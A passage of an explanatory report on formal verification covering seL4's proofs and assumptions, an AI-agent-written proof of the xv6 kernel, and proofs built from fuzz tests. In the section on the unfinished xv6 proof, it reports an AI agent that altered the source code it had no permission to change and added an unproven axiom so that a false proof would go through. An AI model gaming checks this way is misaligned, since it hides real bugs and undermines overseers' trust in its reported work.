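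### Capabilities

A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a channel to another program only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a token that identifies one object and carries certain access rights to it. Programs can't forge capabilities because the kernel keeps them in its own memory. A program can only tell the kernel which of its capabilities to use.

Suppose that seL4 runs a phone with the banking app and the game from the noninterference example. The game sells extra lives, and it sends purchase requests to the banking app through a shared page of memory. The two programs hold these capabilities:

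| Memory | Banking app | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Page 1, account data | Read and write | None |
| Page 2, game data | None | Read and write |
| Page 3, purchase requests | Read | Read and write |

The game can't request page 1 because it has no capability that refers to that page. A program can give another program a copy of a capability, with the same rights or fewer, and take the copy back later. So the game could get access to page 1 only if a program that already has access gave it a copy of its capability.

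Most operating systems instead keep a list for each file of who may use it, and Heiser points out that this allows the following attack. Suppose a backup service may write to the file with the account data, but the game may not. The game asks the service to save a backup under that file's name, and the service overwrites the account data using its own rights. On seL4, the game would have to give the service a capability for the file, and the game has no such capability.

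### Integrity and confidentiality

The integrity theorem states that a program can change only what its capabilities authorize it to change. Even if the game is faulty or malicious, it cannot change page 1, whatever instructions it runs or calls it makes to the kernel. It can still write a false purchase request to page 3, because it has permission to write there. The theorem requires a suitable configuration. If a developer gives the game write access to page 1, the theorem no longer protects the account data.

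The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference. The game reads the same data and gets the same responses from the kernel whatever the owner does in the banking app. Information may still flow from the game to the banking app through page 3, because the configuration allows it.

This theorem holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor on a fixed schedule. If the game could use whatever time the banking app left over, it could work out how busy the banking app was. With a fixed schedule, each might get five milliseconds in turn, and the processor would sit idle during the banking app's turn if the app had nothing to do.

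Until 2026, developers had to compile a single fixed schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced in June that it had implemented and verified a more flexible version. A phone could now use long turns during startup and shorter ones afterwards.

A third theorem, on availability, states that one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. For memory, this follows from an unusual design in which the kernel has no supply of memory to hand out. When a program has the kernel create something, it must provide the memory from its own share, so the game can use up its own memory but not the banking app's.

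### From the specification to machine code

The security theorems are about a specification, and further proofs connect it to the code that runs. The way the kernel chooses the next program shows how the layers differ:

| Layer | How it describes the choice |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Run any program that is ready, or none |
| Design | Search the waiting lists from the highest priority to the lowest, and run the first program that is ready |
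| C code | The same search, using pointers and arrays |
| Machine code | The same search, as instructions for one type of processor |

The developers wrote the design as a working prototype in Haskell and translated it automatically into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in C to make it fast.

Klein and colleagues proved that the design refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the design. In each proof, a relation R states which states of the two layers correspond. Let σ be a state of the upper layer and s a state of the lower one. The proof has to show that

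if R(σ, s) holds and the lower layer can move from s to s′, then the upper layer can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

The design always picks a ready program with the highest priority. The abstract specification allows any ready program, so it has a matching step. If the design could pick a program that was not ready, the specification would have no matching step and the proof would fail.

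This freedom in the specification is harmless for integrity but can let secrets leak, as in Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit. A kernel could satisfy the abstract rule in the table and still choose the next program according to the owner's bank balance. A proof of confidentiality has to rule out such choices, and the fixed schedule does this for the order in which domains run.

The team spent most of its effort proving more than 150 invariants. Some of the hardest concern the reuse of memory. If the kernel turned a block of memory into a page for the game while still using it to store capabilities, the game could write its own capabilities. The kernel must therefore make sure that nothing in a block is still in use before reusing it, but searching all of memory would take too long.

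The kernel keeps a tree that records which capability came from which. One invariant states that every object in use has a capability somewhere. Another states that if the object lies inside a block, its capability is below the block's capability in the tree. Together, these invariants guarantee that if the block's capability has nothing below it, no object in the block is in use. The kernel therefore only has to compare one pointer to confirm that no object in the block is in use.

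The last proof connects the C code to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Compilers are much larger than seL4, probably contain bugs, and may give C code a different meaning from the one used in the proof. An automatic tool therefore checks that the compiled kernel matches the C code's behavior as defined in the proof. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reported that RISC-V was the first 64-bit processor architecture for which this had worked.

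### The cost of the proof and the bugs it found

The 2009 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Its proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. For the AWS-wide authorization engine, the specification and proofs together were only about four times as long as the production code.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and nine into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. By 2026, according to Heiser, the proofs had grown to well over a million lines.

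Before the proof about the C code had properly begun, students were using the kernel in projects and developers were adapting it to another type of processor. This work exposed 16 bugs, and the proof then exposed another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but they were often enough to crash the kernel or make it vulnerable. For example, when no device has sent an interrupt (a signal that it needs attention), the hardware returns 255, but one part of the code checked for 0.

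The 16 bugs turned up during ordinary use, and Klein and colleagues do not report a systematic search like the one for Cedar, so these numbers don't show that proofs find nine times as many bugs as good tests. Random tests that compared the C code with the Haskell prototype might have found many of the typos. The earlier proof about the design had uncovered the more serious mistakes and led to about 500 changes in the specification and design, roughly half of them to fix bugs. Typical faults were missing checks on what a program sends to the kernel and steps that temporarily broke an invariant.

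The effort needed to change a verified kernel varies widely. A new call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify. It introduced capabilities that the kernel creates during a message and deletes after a single use, which broke many existing invariants.

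According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. In that time, developers have found defects in versions of the kernel without a proof, such as the one for several processor cores, and, even in verified versions, small defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. A defect here means that the code departs from the specification, so cases where the specification was not what users wanted do not count.

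At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, visitors tried to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and no one succeeded. This is weaker evidence than the proof because attackers may miss a flaw, as Anderson pointed out in 1972.

### The proofs for each type of processor

Each type of processor needs its own proofs. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, Proofcraft's more recent announcements, and Heiser's report on RISC-V. A dash means that none of these sources reports a proof.

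| Version of seL4 | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes, since 2025 | Yes, since August 2026 | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | – | – | – |
| Mixed-criticality version on RISC-V | Yes, since June 2026 | – | – | – |

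A proof about seL4 may apply only to certain hardware and settings. For 32-bit Arm, the full set of proofs covers one circuit board, the Sabre Lite. For another board with the same type of processor, the seL4 Foundation lists only the proof that the C code matches the specification. On x86, that proof leaves out the "fast path", code that speeds up the most common messages.

The mixed-criticality version is for computers on which vital and less important tasks share a processor, as in a car. Heiser gives the example of a control program that needs to run for 20 milliseconds out of every 100. Giving it absolute priority would block everything else for 20 milliseconds, and the computer might lose network data. This version of seL4 can let a network driver interrupt the control program, but for no more than, say, two out of every ten microseconds. In March 2026 Heiser expected the verification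 to be finished in 2027. Proofcraft completed the main proof for RISC-V in June and plans to adapt it to 64-bit Arm.

All these proofs are for a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel.

### The assumptions

seL4's developers publish the assumptions behind the proofs. For the phone, a false assumption could have the following effects:

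| Assumption | Possible effect if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm). | When the kernel switches programs, it leaves some of the banking app's data in the processor, where the game can read it. |
| The start-up code puts the kernel into a correct first state (about 1,200 lines). | The invariants are false from the beginning, so proving that every step preserves them achieves nothing. |
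| The kernel correctly manages the processor's stored copies of data and address translations. | The processor uses an outdated translation and gives the game a page that the kernel has taken away. |
| The hardware works as the model says. | A memory error turns a capability for page 2 into one for page 1. |
| No device overwrites memory on its own. | A network card writes incoming data over the kernel. |
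| The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses work normally. | The kernel reads or changes a different piece of memory from the one in the proof. |
| The logic is consistent, and Isabelle has checked the proof correctly. | The proof contains a mistake that nobody has noticed. |

Where there is no proof about the machine code, the compiler belongs on this list too.

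An attack can break the proof's assumption about hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same parts of memory so often that nearby bits change, which the proof assumes cannot happen.

The assumption about devices often matters in practice because many devices can read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's access checks. Drivers on seL4 run as ordinary programs, so a faulty driver normally can't harm the kernel, but it could make such a device write to the wrong address. Many computers have a component called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can reach. The proof doesn't cover the IOMMU in any verified configuration, so the developers say that drivers for these devices must be verified for the kernel's proof to apply.

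The condition about the kernel's own memory accesses is the only one in the table that concerns a gap inside the verified code. Isabelle requires a proof of every step from first principles, but here the developers chose the necessary conditions themselves, and Isabelle could not check that they had included them all. The developers think a mistake in Isabelle is very unlikely, because only a small part of it has to be correct and a separate program can check its proofs. The other assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

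### Timing channels

The confidentiality theorem has one more assumption, and the developers state openly that it is false. It says that the hardware model includes every way in which information can pass from one program to another. The model leaves out time, so the game could learn something about the banking app like this:

1. The game reads enough of its own data to fill the cache, a small, fast memory that both programs share.
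2. The banking app runs, and its data pushes some of the game's data out of the cache.
3. The game reads its own data again and measures how long each read takes. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the banking app used, and so which memory addresses it may have accessed.

The game has read only its own memory, so the kernel has enforced every access right. The theorem still holds for the channels in the model, such as data left behind in the kernel's memory. The integrity theorem is unaffected, because measuring time does not change anyone's data.

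*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a defence called time protection. The kernel gives each domain its own part of the large cache. It can't divide the smaller caches inside the processor core, so it erases them whenever it switches domains. The time this takes could also reveal information, so the kernel then waits until a fixed time has passed. Researchers built this for Arm and x86 processors and tested it in 2019, and later adapted it to RISC-V with extra hardware support.

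To prove that time protection works, the researchers need to know which memory the kernel touches, but not how long each operation takes. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) gives the main property in the original plan as the kernel touching only addresses that belong to the domain it is working for, so that it cannot disturb another domain's part of the cache. By July 2026, the researchers were trying to prove an invariant that the kernel's references never point outside a fixed set of addresses. The proof about the abstract specification and the work to extend it to the C code were both still in progress.

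That work assumes complete isolation, but the banking app and the game share page 3. When the banking app reads a purchase request, it changes what is in the cache, and the game can detect this by timing its own access to the page. This leaks information from the banking app to the game, which the configuration forbids. Copying each message to separate memory would prevent the leak but is slow, and reserving part of the cache for shared pages wastes space. The researchers are now working with an experimental RISC-V processor that can erase a chosen part of its large cache.

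### Programs on top of the kernel

The kernel enforces whatever distribution of capabilities the phone's developers choose. If they mistakenly give the game read access to page 1, the game can read the account data without breaking any rule. seL4 has a language for describing which program gets which capabilities, and a program that sets up the system from that description. A proof for 32-bit Arm shows that the resulting setup matches the description, but someone still has to check that the description is right.

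The kernel also can't protect the account data from the banking app itself. If a bug makes the app send the data to a stranger over a network connection it is allowed to use, the app has violated no access right. Heiser's answer is to build systems from many small programs that are easier to check. In LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4, the driver for one network device has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Early experiments suggest that automatic tools can verify programs of this size.

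To verify a program that runs on seL4, one has to know exactly what the kernel's calls do for it. Suppose the banking app calls "receive" to wait for a signal from the game:

1. There is no signal yet, so the kernel pauses the banking app and runs other programs.
2. The other programs make calls that have nothing to do with the banking app.
3. The game sends a signal.
4. The kernel wakes the banking app, and its call returns with the signal.

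The banking app's developer relies on the rule that when "receive" returns, a signal has arrived. This rule covers the whole wait, which includes the game's call and any number of unrelated ones. But the existing theorems describe each call separately. They show that the kernel doesn't crash, that its invariants still hold after the call, and that the code follows the specification.

Sison concludes that seL4 "has not been proved functionally correct enough to verify its users". Sison and colleagues have proved some of the necessary facts, for example that "receive" leaves most of the relevant information about the waiting program unchanged. But as far as they know, nobody has solved the general problem for calls in which one program waits for another. Until someone does, proofs about programs that run on seL4 have to assume that such calls work as expected. This does not mean that anyone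 has found a mistake in the calls.

### "Verified" and "secure"

seL4's developers argue that their assumptions are not a weakness, because the list reduces what people have to trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small and specific points. Klein and colleagues also discuss the objection that a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They accept this, but note that the specification is a third as long as the C code in the same notation and easier to reason about. In another account of the work, also titled *seL4*, the developers write that the proof does not make the kernel "secure for all purposes", since security depends on the whole system, including the people who use it.

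Many people will see the word "verified" without ever reading the list. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns against four conclusions that they might draw:

| Mistaken conclusion | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|
| I have downloaded seL4, so I have a verified kernel. | Only some configurations have proofs. |
| My system uses a verified configuration, so it keeps programs apart. | This also depends on how I have designed and set up the system. |
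| The kernel is verified, so it has no bugs. | The proofs have assumptions and a limited scope. |
| Another product is "verified", so it has proofs like seL4's. | The word may refer to a much weaker property, such as never dividing by zero. |

Andronick worked on the original proof and now heads both Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, so this warning comes from someone with an interest in promoting seL4. Two keynotes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) make similar points. Anjana Rajan argues that a system can be unpredictable even if each part behaves exactly as proved. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, blames the slow adoption of such proofs partly on "a history of over-promising".

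The distinction may soon matter under European law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products and will apply in full from December 2027. Authorities will presume a product meets the requirements if it follows the official standards. The draft standard for operating systems did not originally mention formal verification, so a verified kernel would still have needed weaker evidence, such as an automatic search for memory errors. Andronick reports that the draft now includes proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, although the standard was not yet final at the time of the report. An assessor can't tell from the name seL4 alone which of these three proofs a product has. On an x86 processor, for example, seL4 has only the proof of functional correctness.

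## The xv6 kernel: a proof written with AI agents

seL4's developers designed their kernel for verification and kept drivers and file systems out of it. xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, and nobody wrote it with verification in mind. Its kernel includes a file system and a disk driver, and it runs on several processor cores at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a machine-checked proof about the whole compiled kernel. AI agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote most of it.

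The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The project took 102 days and exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in grep, a search program that comes with it. It also exposed a bug in the official model of RISC-V processors and another in a tool that translates this model.

### The outputs that the theorem allows

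The main theorem is about the console, where the user types commands and reads the results. When xv6 starts, a program called init prints a message and launches the shell, which runs the user's commands. The command `echo hello world` makes the shell run echo, a program that prints whatever follows its name.

| The user types | The console shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `echo hello world` | hello world | Allowed |
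| `echo foo` | An error message that the shell could not start echo | Allowed |
| `echo foo` | bar | Forbidden |
| `seccomp xx`, which runs the unverified program xx in a sandbox | Anything until the next restart, then normal behavior | Allowed |
| `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell | Anything, even after a restart | Unspecified |

The theorem has the form of an implication. Let h be the history of everything that the user has typed and the system has printed. For every possible run,

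if disc(h), then legal(h).

disc(h) means that the user has typed only supported commands, which are echo, cat, grep, sync, seccomp and many combinations of them. legal(h) means that the theorem allows the output. Overwriting the shell makes disc(h) false, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the console. The kernel still maintains its own invariants, whatever the user types.

The proof of a rule about one printed line has to cover most of the system. The disk must contain the right version of echo, even after earlier power failures. The kernel must load it correctly, give it its own memory, handle interrupts while it runs, and send its output to the console. The proof also covers the machine code of init, the shell and the five supported programs.

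### Isolation of arbitrary programs

The console theorem rests on a more general theorem about the kernel. The general theorem implies kernel integrity, so the kernel never jumps to an arbitrary address, for example, or frees the same memory twice. It also implies process isolation, so no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, and a program can enter the kernel only through the entry point the kernel has set up. Finally, it implies that the file system stays consistent if the power fails at any moment.

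Kaashoek and Zeldovich used an invariant about the processor to prove isolation for programs that nobody has examined. Among other things, the invariant requires that the processor is in its restricted user mode and that the program can reach only its own memory. The proof shows that after any instruction the processor might execute next, either the invariant still holds or the processor has jumped to the kernel's entry point. By induction, this covers any program running for any length of time.

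The invariant originally also required the processor core to be awake. The proof failed at the WRS.NTO instruction, which lets a user program put the core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, so the revised invariant allows it.

The seccomp sandbox further restricts the system calls an unverified program can make. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote it for this project, modeling it on the Linux mechanism of the same name. It blocks the system calls for opening files, adding or removing file names, creating directories and device files, and killing processes. Any process the program starts inherits the same restrictions. The theorem implies that a sandboxed program cannot modify any files except already-open ones it inherited access to.

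The program still has access to the console, so it could print a fake shell prompt or leave a process running that prints something later. The theorem therefore allows any output after `seccomp xx` until the machine restarts.

### Eight cores and one counter

The payment gate proof assumed that nothing happens between the check and the update. The xv6 proof has to justify such assumptions for eight cores, interrupts, and a disk controller that writes to memory on its own. Their actions can occur in too many possible orders to check each one.

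Concurrent separation logic avoids this by tracking who owns each piece of memory. A proof about a function may use only what the function owns. Suppose that several cores increase a shared counter protected by a lock. The lock is a number in memory, and its invariant says that at every moment

either the lock is 0 and owns the counter, or the lock is 1.

A core that changes the lock from 0 to 1 takes ownership of the counter, and it must give ownership back before it resets the lock to 0. In between, it can read 5, calculate 6 and write 6 as if no other core were running, because no other core can own the counter. If every function follows these rules, a general theorem guarantees that the whole system works whatever order events happen in.

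Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, extends this method to hardware by also assigning owners to processor registers, the tables that translate memory addresses, and the disk controller's buffers. The proof therefore covers several things that seL4's proof assumes, including hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and a device that writes directly to memory.

### A proof about the binary

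The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. If a compiler bug made the kernel unsafe, the bug would be in those bytes and the proof would fail. The theorem doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, so the compiler is not part of the trusted computing base. seL4's developers needed a separate proof to remove the compiler from theirs.

One optimization shows what such a proof has to deal with. The kernel keeps its process records in a row, each 360 bytes long. To find a record's position in the row, the C code takes its distance from the start and divides by 360. The compiler, GCC, replaced this slow division. Its code first divides by 8, which only requires shifting the bits, and then multiplies by a 64-bit number M with the property that

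45 × M = 1 (mod 2⁶⁴).

Since 360 = 8 × 45, the distance divided by 8 is 45k, where k is the position. The processor multiplies this by M and keeps only the last 64 bits of the product, which equal k. The xv6 proof includes a proof that this trick works.

The theorem applies only to this one binary. A small change to the source code can shift addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the agents needed a median of 35 minutes and two human prompts. The slowest update took 12.2 hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair the proofs after every recompilation.

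### Progress, leaks and the hardware model

The theorem contains only safety properties, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it produces output. But the theorem does not rule out the system getting stuck, and the kernel still stops deliberately when it runs out of certain resources, such as records for files in use.

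The proof also does not cover noninterference, which has been proved for seL4 on some processors. For example, all xv6 programs draw on the same supply of memory, so a failed request for memory reveals something about how much the other programs are using.

The theorem also assumes that cores' writes to memory become visible in a single order, although a core may read out of order. RISC-V processors may follow looser rules, and the theorem does not cover those that do.

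The trusted computing base includes Rocq's proof checker, the official processor model and its translation into Rocq, and a script that converts the kernel's binary into a form Rocq can use. It also includes the models of shared memory, devices and power failures that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote themselves. The main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus 21,212 lines for the processor model. That is a lot to check by hand, but it is less than 2% of the whole development.

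To check the hardware model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 short test programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and tried to reproduce each result in the model. This is differential testing applied to the assumptions of a proof. It revealed 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but the disk model processed all requests in order, whereas the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. The memory model was also too simple to produce some of the results. They corrected both models and adapted the proofs.

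### The work of the humans and the agents

The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts totaling about 160,000 words. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, such as a request to finish the proof of one function. The agents produced 489,448 messages and ran for 2,153 hours, with up to eight sessions in parallel. These figures are slightly too low because about 9% of the session records are missing. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and rented computers cost extra.

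By comparison, the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, but the two projects proved different things, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on an existing logic and processor model. Still, another project supports the idea that agents save a lot of time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a 7,800-line proof about a compiler took about 96 hours with Claude Code, while a comparable one had taken several months by hand. Zeldovich has worked with Anthropic on its proofs for open-source libraries, so he is not entirely independent of the company whose agents he used.

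The researchers' main job was to design the framework and choose the abstractions. For example, the agents first described every file operation in terms of the raw blocks on the disk, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. The researchers made them introduce the concepts of a file and a directory, and the agents could then finish the proofs. The agents were also bad at deciding which function should own which data, but they wrote the proofs well once those decisions were made.

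When a goal was too vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich usually discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. They say that in each of these cases they had not fully understood the problem themselves. In another case, an agent was stuck for about two days on the part of the kernel that keeps disk blocks in memory. Two other agents then reviewed its plan, which went through about ten rounds of revision in a few hours. The agent then finished the proof in two hours.

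Nobody had to read the proofs, because Rocq checks them. The specifications of individual functions also needed less attention than usual. If an agent makes a specification too weak, the proof of another function that relies on it should fail. If a specification requires too much, the function's callers cannot meet its conditions. The main theorem does not mention these specifications, so a mistake in one of them cannot make the theorem false.

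However, Rocq cannot check whether a theorem states what the researchers meant to prove. At one point, a crash-safety theorem in the project was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent to archive all finished projects and it replied that this one was unfinished.

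### A proof that an agent could not finish

Many of the bugs came to light because a proof got stuck. One of them was in the code that deletes files. xv6 gives each file on the disk a number and keeps a record in memory of how many users the file has. The bug needs two processes, A and B:

1. A deletes a file. The kernel marks the file's number as free but has not yet removed A from the record in memory.
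2. B creates a new file and gets the same number. The kernel finds the old record and raises its count from 1 to 2.
3. B deletes its new file. The count falls from 2 to 1, so the kernel leaves the cleanup to the last user.
4. The kernel finally removes A, and the count falls to 0. But it has already done A's cleanup, so it does not free the new file.

The new file now has no name and no users, but its number stays occupied until the machine restarts. To catch this, a test would have to hit the short gap between the first and last steps.

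The agent was trying to prove that a newly created file gets a number not already in use. A bug in the kernel made this false, but the agent did not recognize it. In one attempt it changed the xv6 source code to make the proof work, and in another it added the missing claim as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers caught the change to the source because the agent had no permission to alter the official version. They caught the axiom because an automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem depends on. They then fixed the bug by having the kernel free the number only after lowering the count.

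### Bugs in the model and bugs it can hide

The bug in the official processor model was found in a similar way. Processors use a table to look up which memory a program may access, and they mark entries that a program has used. In the model, a core wrote this mark without checking whether the entry was still valid. If another core had just removed the entry to take the memory away, the write restored the entry. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not prove their invariant about these tables, and the model's developers agreed that the model was wrong. A later translation of the proof from Rocq to Lean exposed the other tool's bug. The Lean version of the model evaluated B in a condition "A and B" even when A was false and B should not have run.

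If a model makes the hardware look worse than it is, someone will probably notice because the error can block a proof, but a model that makes the hardware look better than it is can hide a bug. The xv6 kernel had such a bug in its handling of the instruction cache, where a core keeps copies of instructions it may need soon. On RISC-V, these copies can be outdated after the kernel loads a new program into memory. Unless the kernel executes the fence.i instruction, the core may run leftover instructions from a program that previously used the same memory.

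xv6 did not execute fence.i before it started a user program. Its developers had tested it only on the emulator QEMU, which did not show this behavior in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's tests, whereas the real board did. The first version of their paper did not yet model outdated instruction caches, and a proof based on that model could not have revealed the missing instruction.

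## Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The xv6 proof took 102 days for a single kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They could cover so many because every proof concerned the same simple property and the libraries already had fuzz tests that could be turned into specifications. The project therefore allows a direct comparison of tests and proofs.

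The fuzz tests belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes an input to the library being tested. For an image library, the entry point might take any sequence of bytes, try to open it as a picture and then close it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved theorems for 239 entry points.

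### From the inputs tried to all inputs

Let ok(x) mean that the program exits normally on the input x, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of a block of memory) or a failed assertion. If a fuzzer has tried N inputs and found no problem, the tester knows

ok(x₁), ok(x₂), …, ok(x_N).

The theorem for the same entry point is

for every input x under 64 MB, ok(x).

Running a fuzzer longer can't turn the first statement into the second. There are 256¹⁰ ten-byte inputs, and a fuzzer testing a million per second would need about 38 billion years to test them all.

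A proof instead follows the steps of the program. Suppose a parser reads quoted text byte by byte until it meets the closing quotation mark. Let n be the length of the input and i the number of bytes read so far. Reading another byte is safe only if i < n. If the code checks this before every read, then i ≤ n is an invariant, because i starts at 0 and increases only when it is below n. This argument holds for inputs of any length.

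If the programmer forgot the check, an input without a closing quotation mark makes the parser read past the end. A fuzzer would probably find such an input quickly. The proof attempt would fail at the read, because nothing in the code guarantees that i < n.

The real theorems come with conditions, which EconoTimes lists. Each of them leaves something out:

| Condition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
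| The input is under 64 MB. | Bugs that need a longer input |
| The input arrives through the chosen entry point. | Library functions that this entry point never calls |
| The program is a static binary, which contains all the library code it uses. | Programs that load libraries when they start |
| The processor is a RISC-V processor that behaves like the model. | Versions for other processors, and hardware faults |
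| Linux behaves like the model. | Errors in the real kernel |
| The program has one thread, so it does one thing at a time. | Bugs that depend on the timing of parallel actions |
| The program has a fixed amount of memory. | Requests for memory that fail on a smaller computer |

Most servers and laptops have x86 or Arm processors. A compiler produces different instructions for them, so the theorem does not apply to the version that most people run. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a whole Linux process running an x86 program. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind and notes that x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V.

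### 180 million lines of proof

Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both report about 180 million lines. That is an average of about 750,000 lines per entry point. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines but does not explain the higher figure.

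One entry point for a parser has 391 lines of code and a proof of about 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 per line of code. For seL4, the ratio in 2009 was about 23. But the parser's proof is about machine code, and a static binary also includes every library function the program uses, so a short program can become thousands of instructions. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. The xv6 proof needed more than 180 lines per kernel instruction, but it covered eight cores, a file system and power failures.

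The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. That is very little time for 123 libraries, although it does not include the time spent earlier writing the fuzz tests.

In an account of its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a collection of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, so the 239 proved entry points are around 3% of them. The proved ones are also not a random sample. Anthropic is publishing specifications for some targets that it could not prove, and these may well be the more complicated ones. Other targets had bugs that Claude had to fix first, so their theorems hold for the repaired programs and give no guarantee to anyone still using the old versions.

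### A bug that needs 20 megabytes

According to OpenNET, the attempted proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control.

Another bug, in a decompressor (a program that restores compressed data), is triggered only by an input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers rarely try inputs that long because short ones run faster and have fewer bytes to vary, so testing them yields more information per second. If running time grows in proportion to length, a fuzzer can try 5,000 inputs of 4 kilobytes in the time it takes to try one of 20 MB. A long input must also have the right content to trigger the bug.

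Some bugs depend on the length of the input. Suppose a program uses a 24-bit counter to track how many bytes it has read. The counter wraps around to zero after 16,777,215. Every input shorter than 16 MB works correctly, so a fuzzer limited to those inputs will never find the bug, however many it tries. The 3/N bound would cover only those short inputs.

An attempted proof would expose the problem without anyone having to run a long input. Proving that the counter is correct after each step requires showing that adding one never exceeds the limit. That is false when inputs can be as large as 64 MB, so the proof fails.

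The limit in the theorem also matters. If Anthropic and Theorem had chosen a limit of 10 MB instead of 64 MB, the decompressor bug could not have made the theorem false, and the proof might have succeeded with the bug still in the program.

### Seven planted bugs

Anthropic and Theorem also compared tests and proofs on planted bugs. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to prove that the interpreter follows its specification. Following the specification is a much stronger property than not crashing, because the interpreter must also produce the right results. Random tests missed five of the seven bugs planted in the interpreter, and the proof missed none.

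The specification describes the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. It had to be derived from CPython because Python has no precise written definition (Andrews and Zhang, 2026, *Formalizing CPython*). The manual leaves out many odd cases, and in practice CPython's behavior defines the language.

A proof cannot show that such a specification is right, so random tests were needed. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython ran more than 1.7 million random programs and agreed on 99.95% of them. The remaining disagreements, about 850, were all known edge cases. Since the interpreter provably follows its specification, these disagreements should come from the specification and not from the Rust code. Random tests seem to be good at checking specifications. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026),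 a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that such tests were better than symbolic methods at finding problems in AI-written Lean specifications.

Seven bugs are too few to estimate a detection rate. Suppose that they were a random sample of all possible bugs and that the proof detects a share r of these. The probability of detecting all seven is r⁷. Setting this to 5%, as in the 3/N bound, gives

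r⁷ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.65.

So the result would be compatible with a proof that misses a third of all bugs. The random tests caught two of the seven bugs, which is compatible with any detection rate from about 4% to 71%. The seven bugs, like those planted in the machine that tracks secret data, are not a random sample. Different bugs, or a better generator, could have made the tests look much better.

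The number of bugs tested matters less for the proof, though. If a bug makes the interpreter violate its specification, the theorem is false, and a sound checker will not accept a proof of it. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the specification covers the behavior that these seven bugs changed. A bug in something the specification leaves out, such as running time, would not affect the proof.

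A failed proof is also weaker evidence of a bug than a failed test. Verus relies on an automatic solver, as does the tool behind Amazon's authorization engine, where small, harmless changes often made the solver fail. Measuring how often the proof raises false alarms would require making harmless changes to the interpreter as well and counting how many break the proof.

### Fractional proofs

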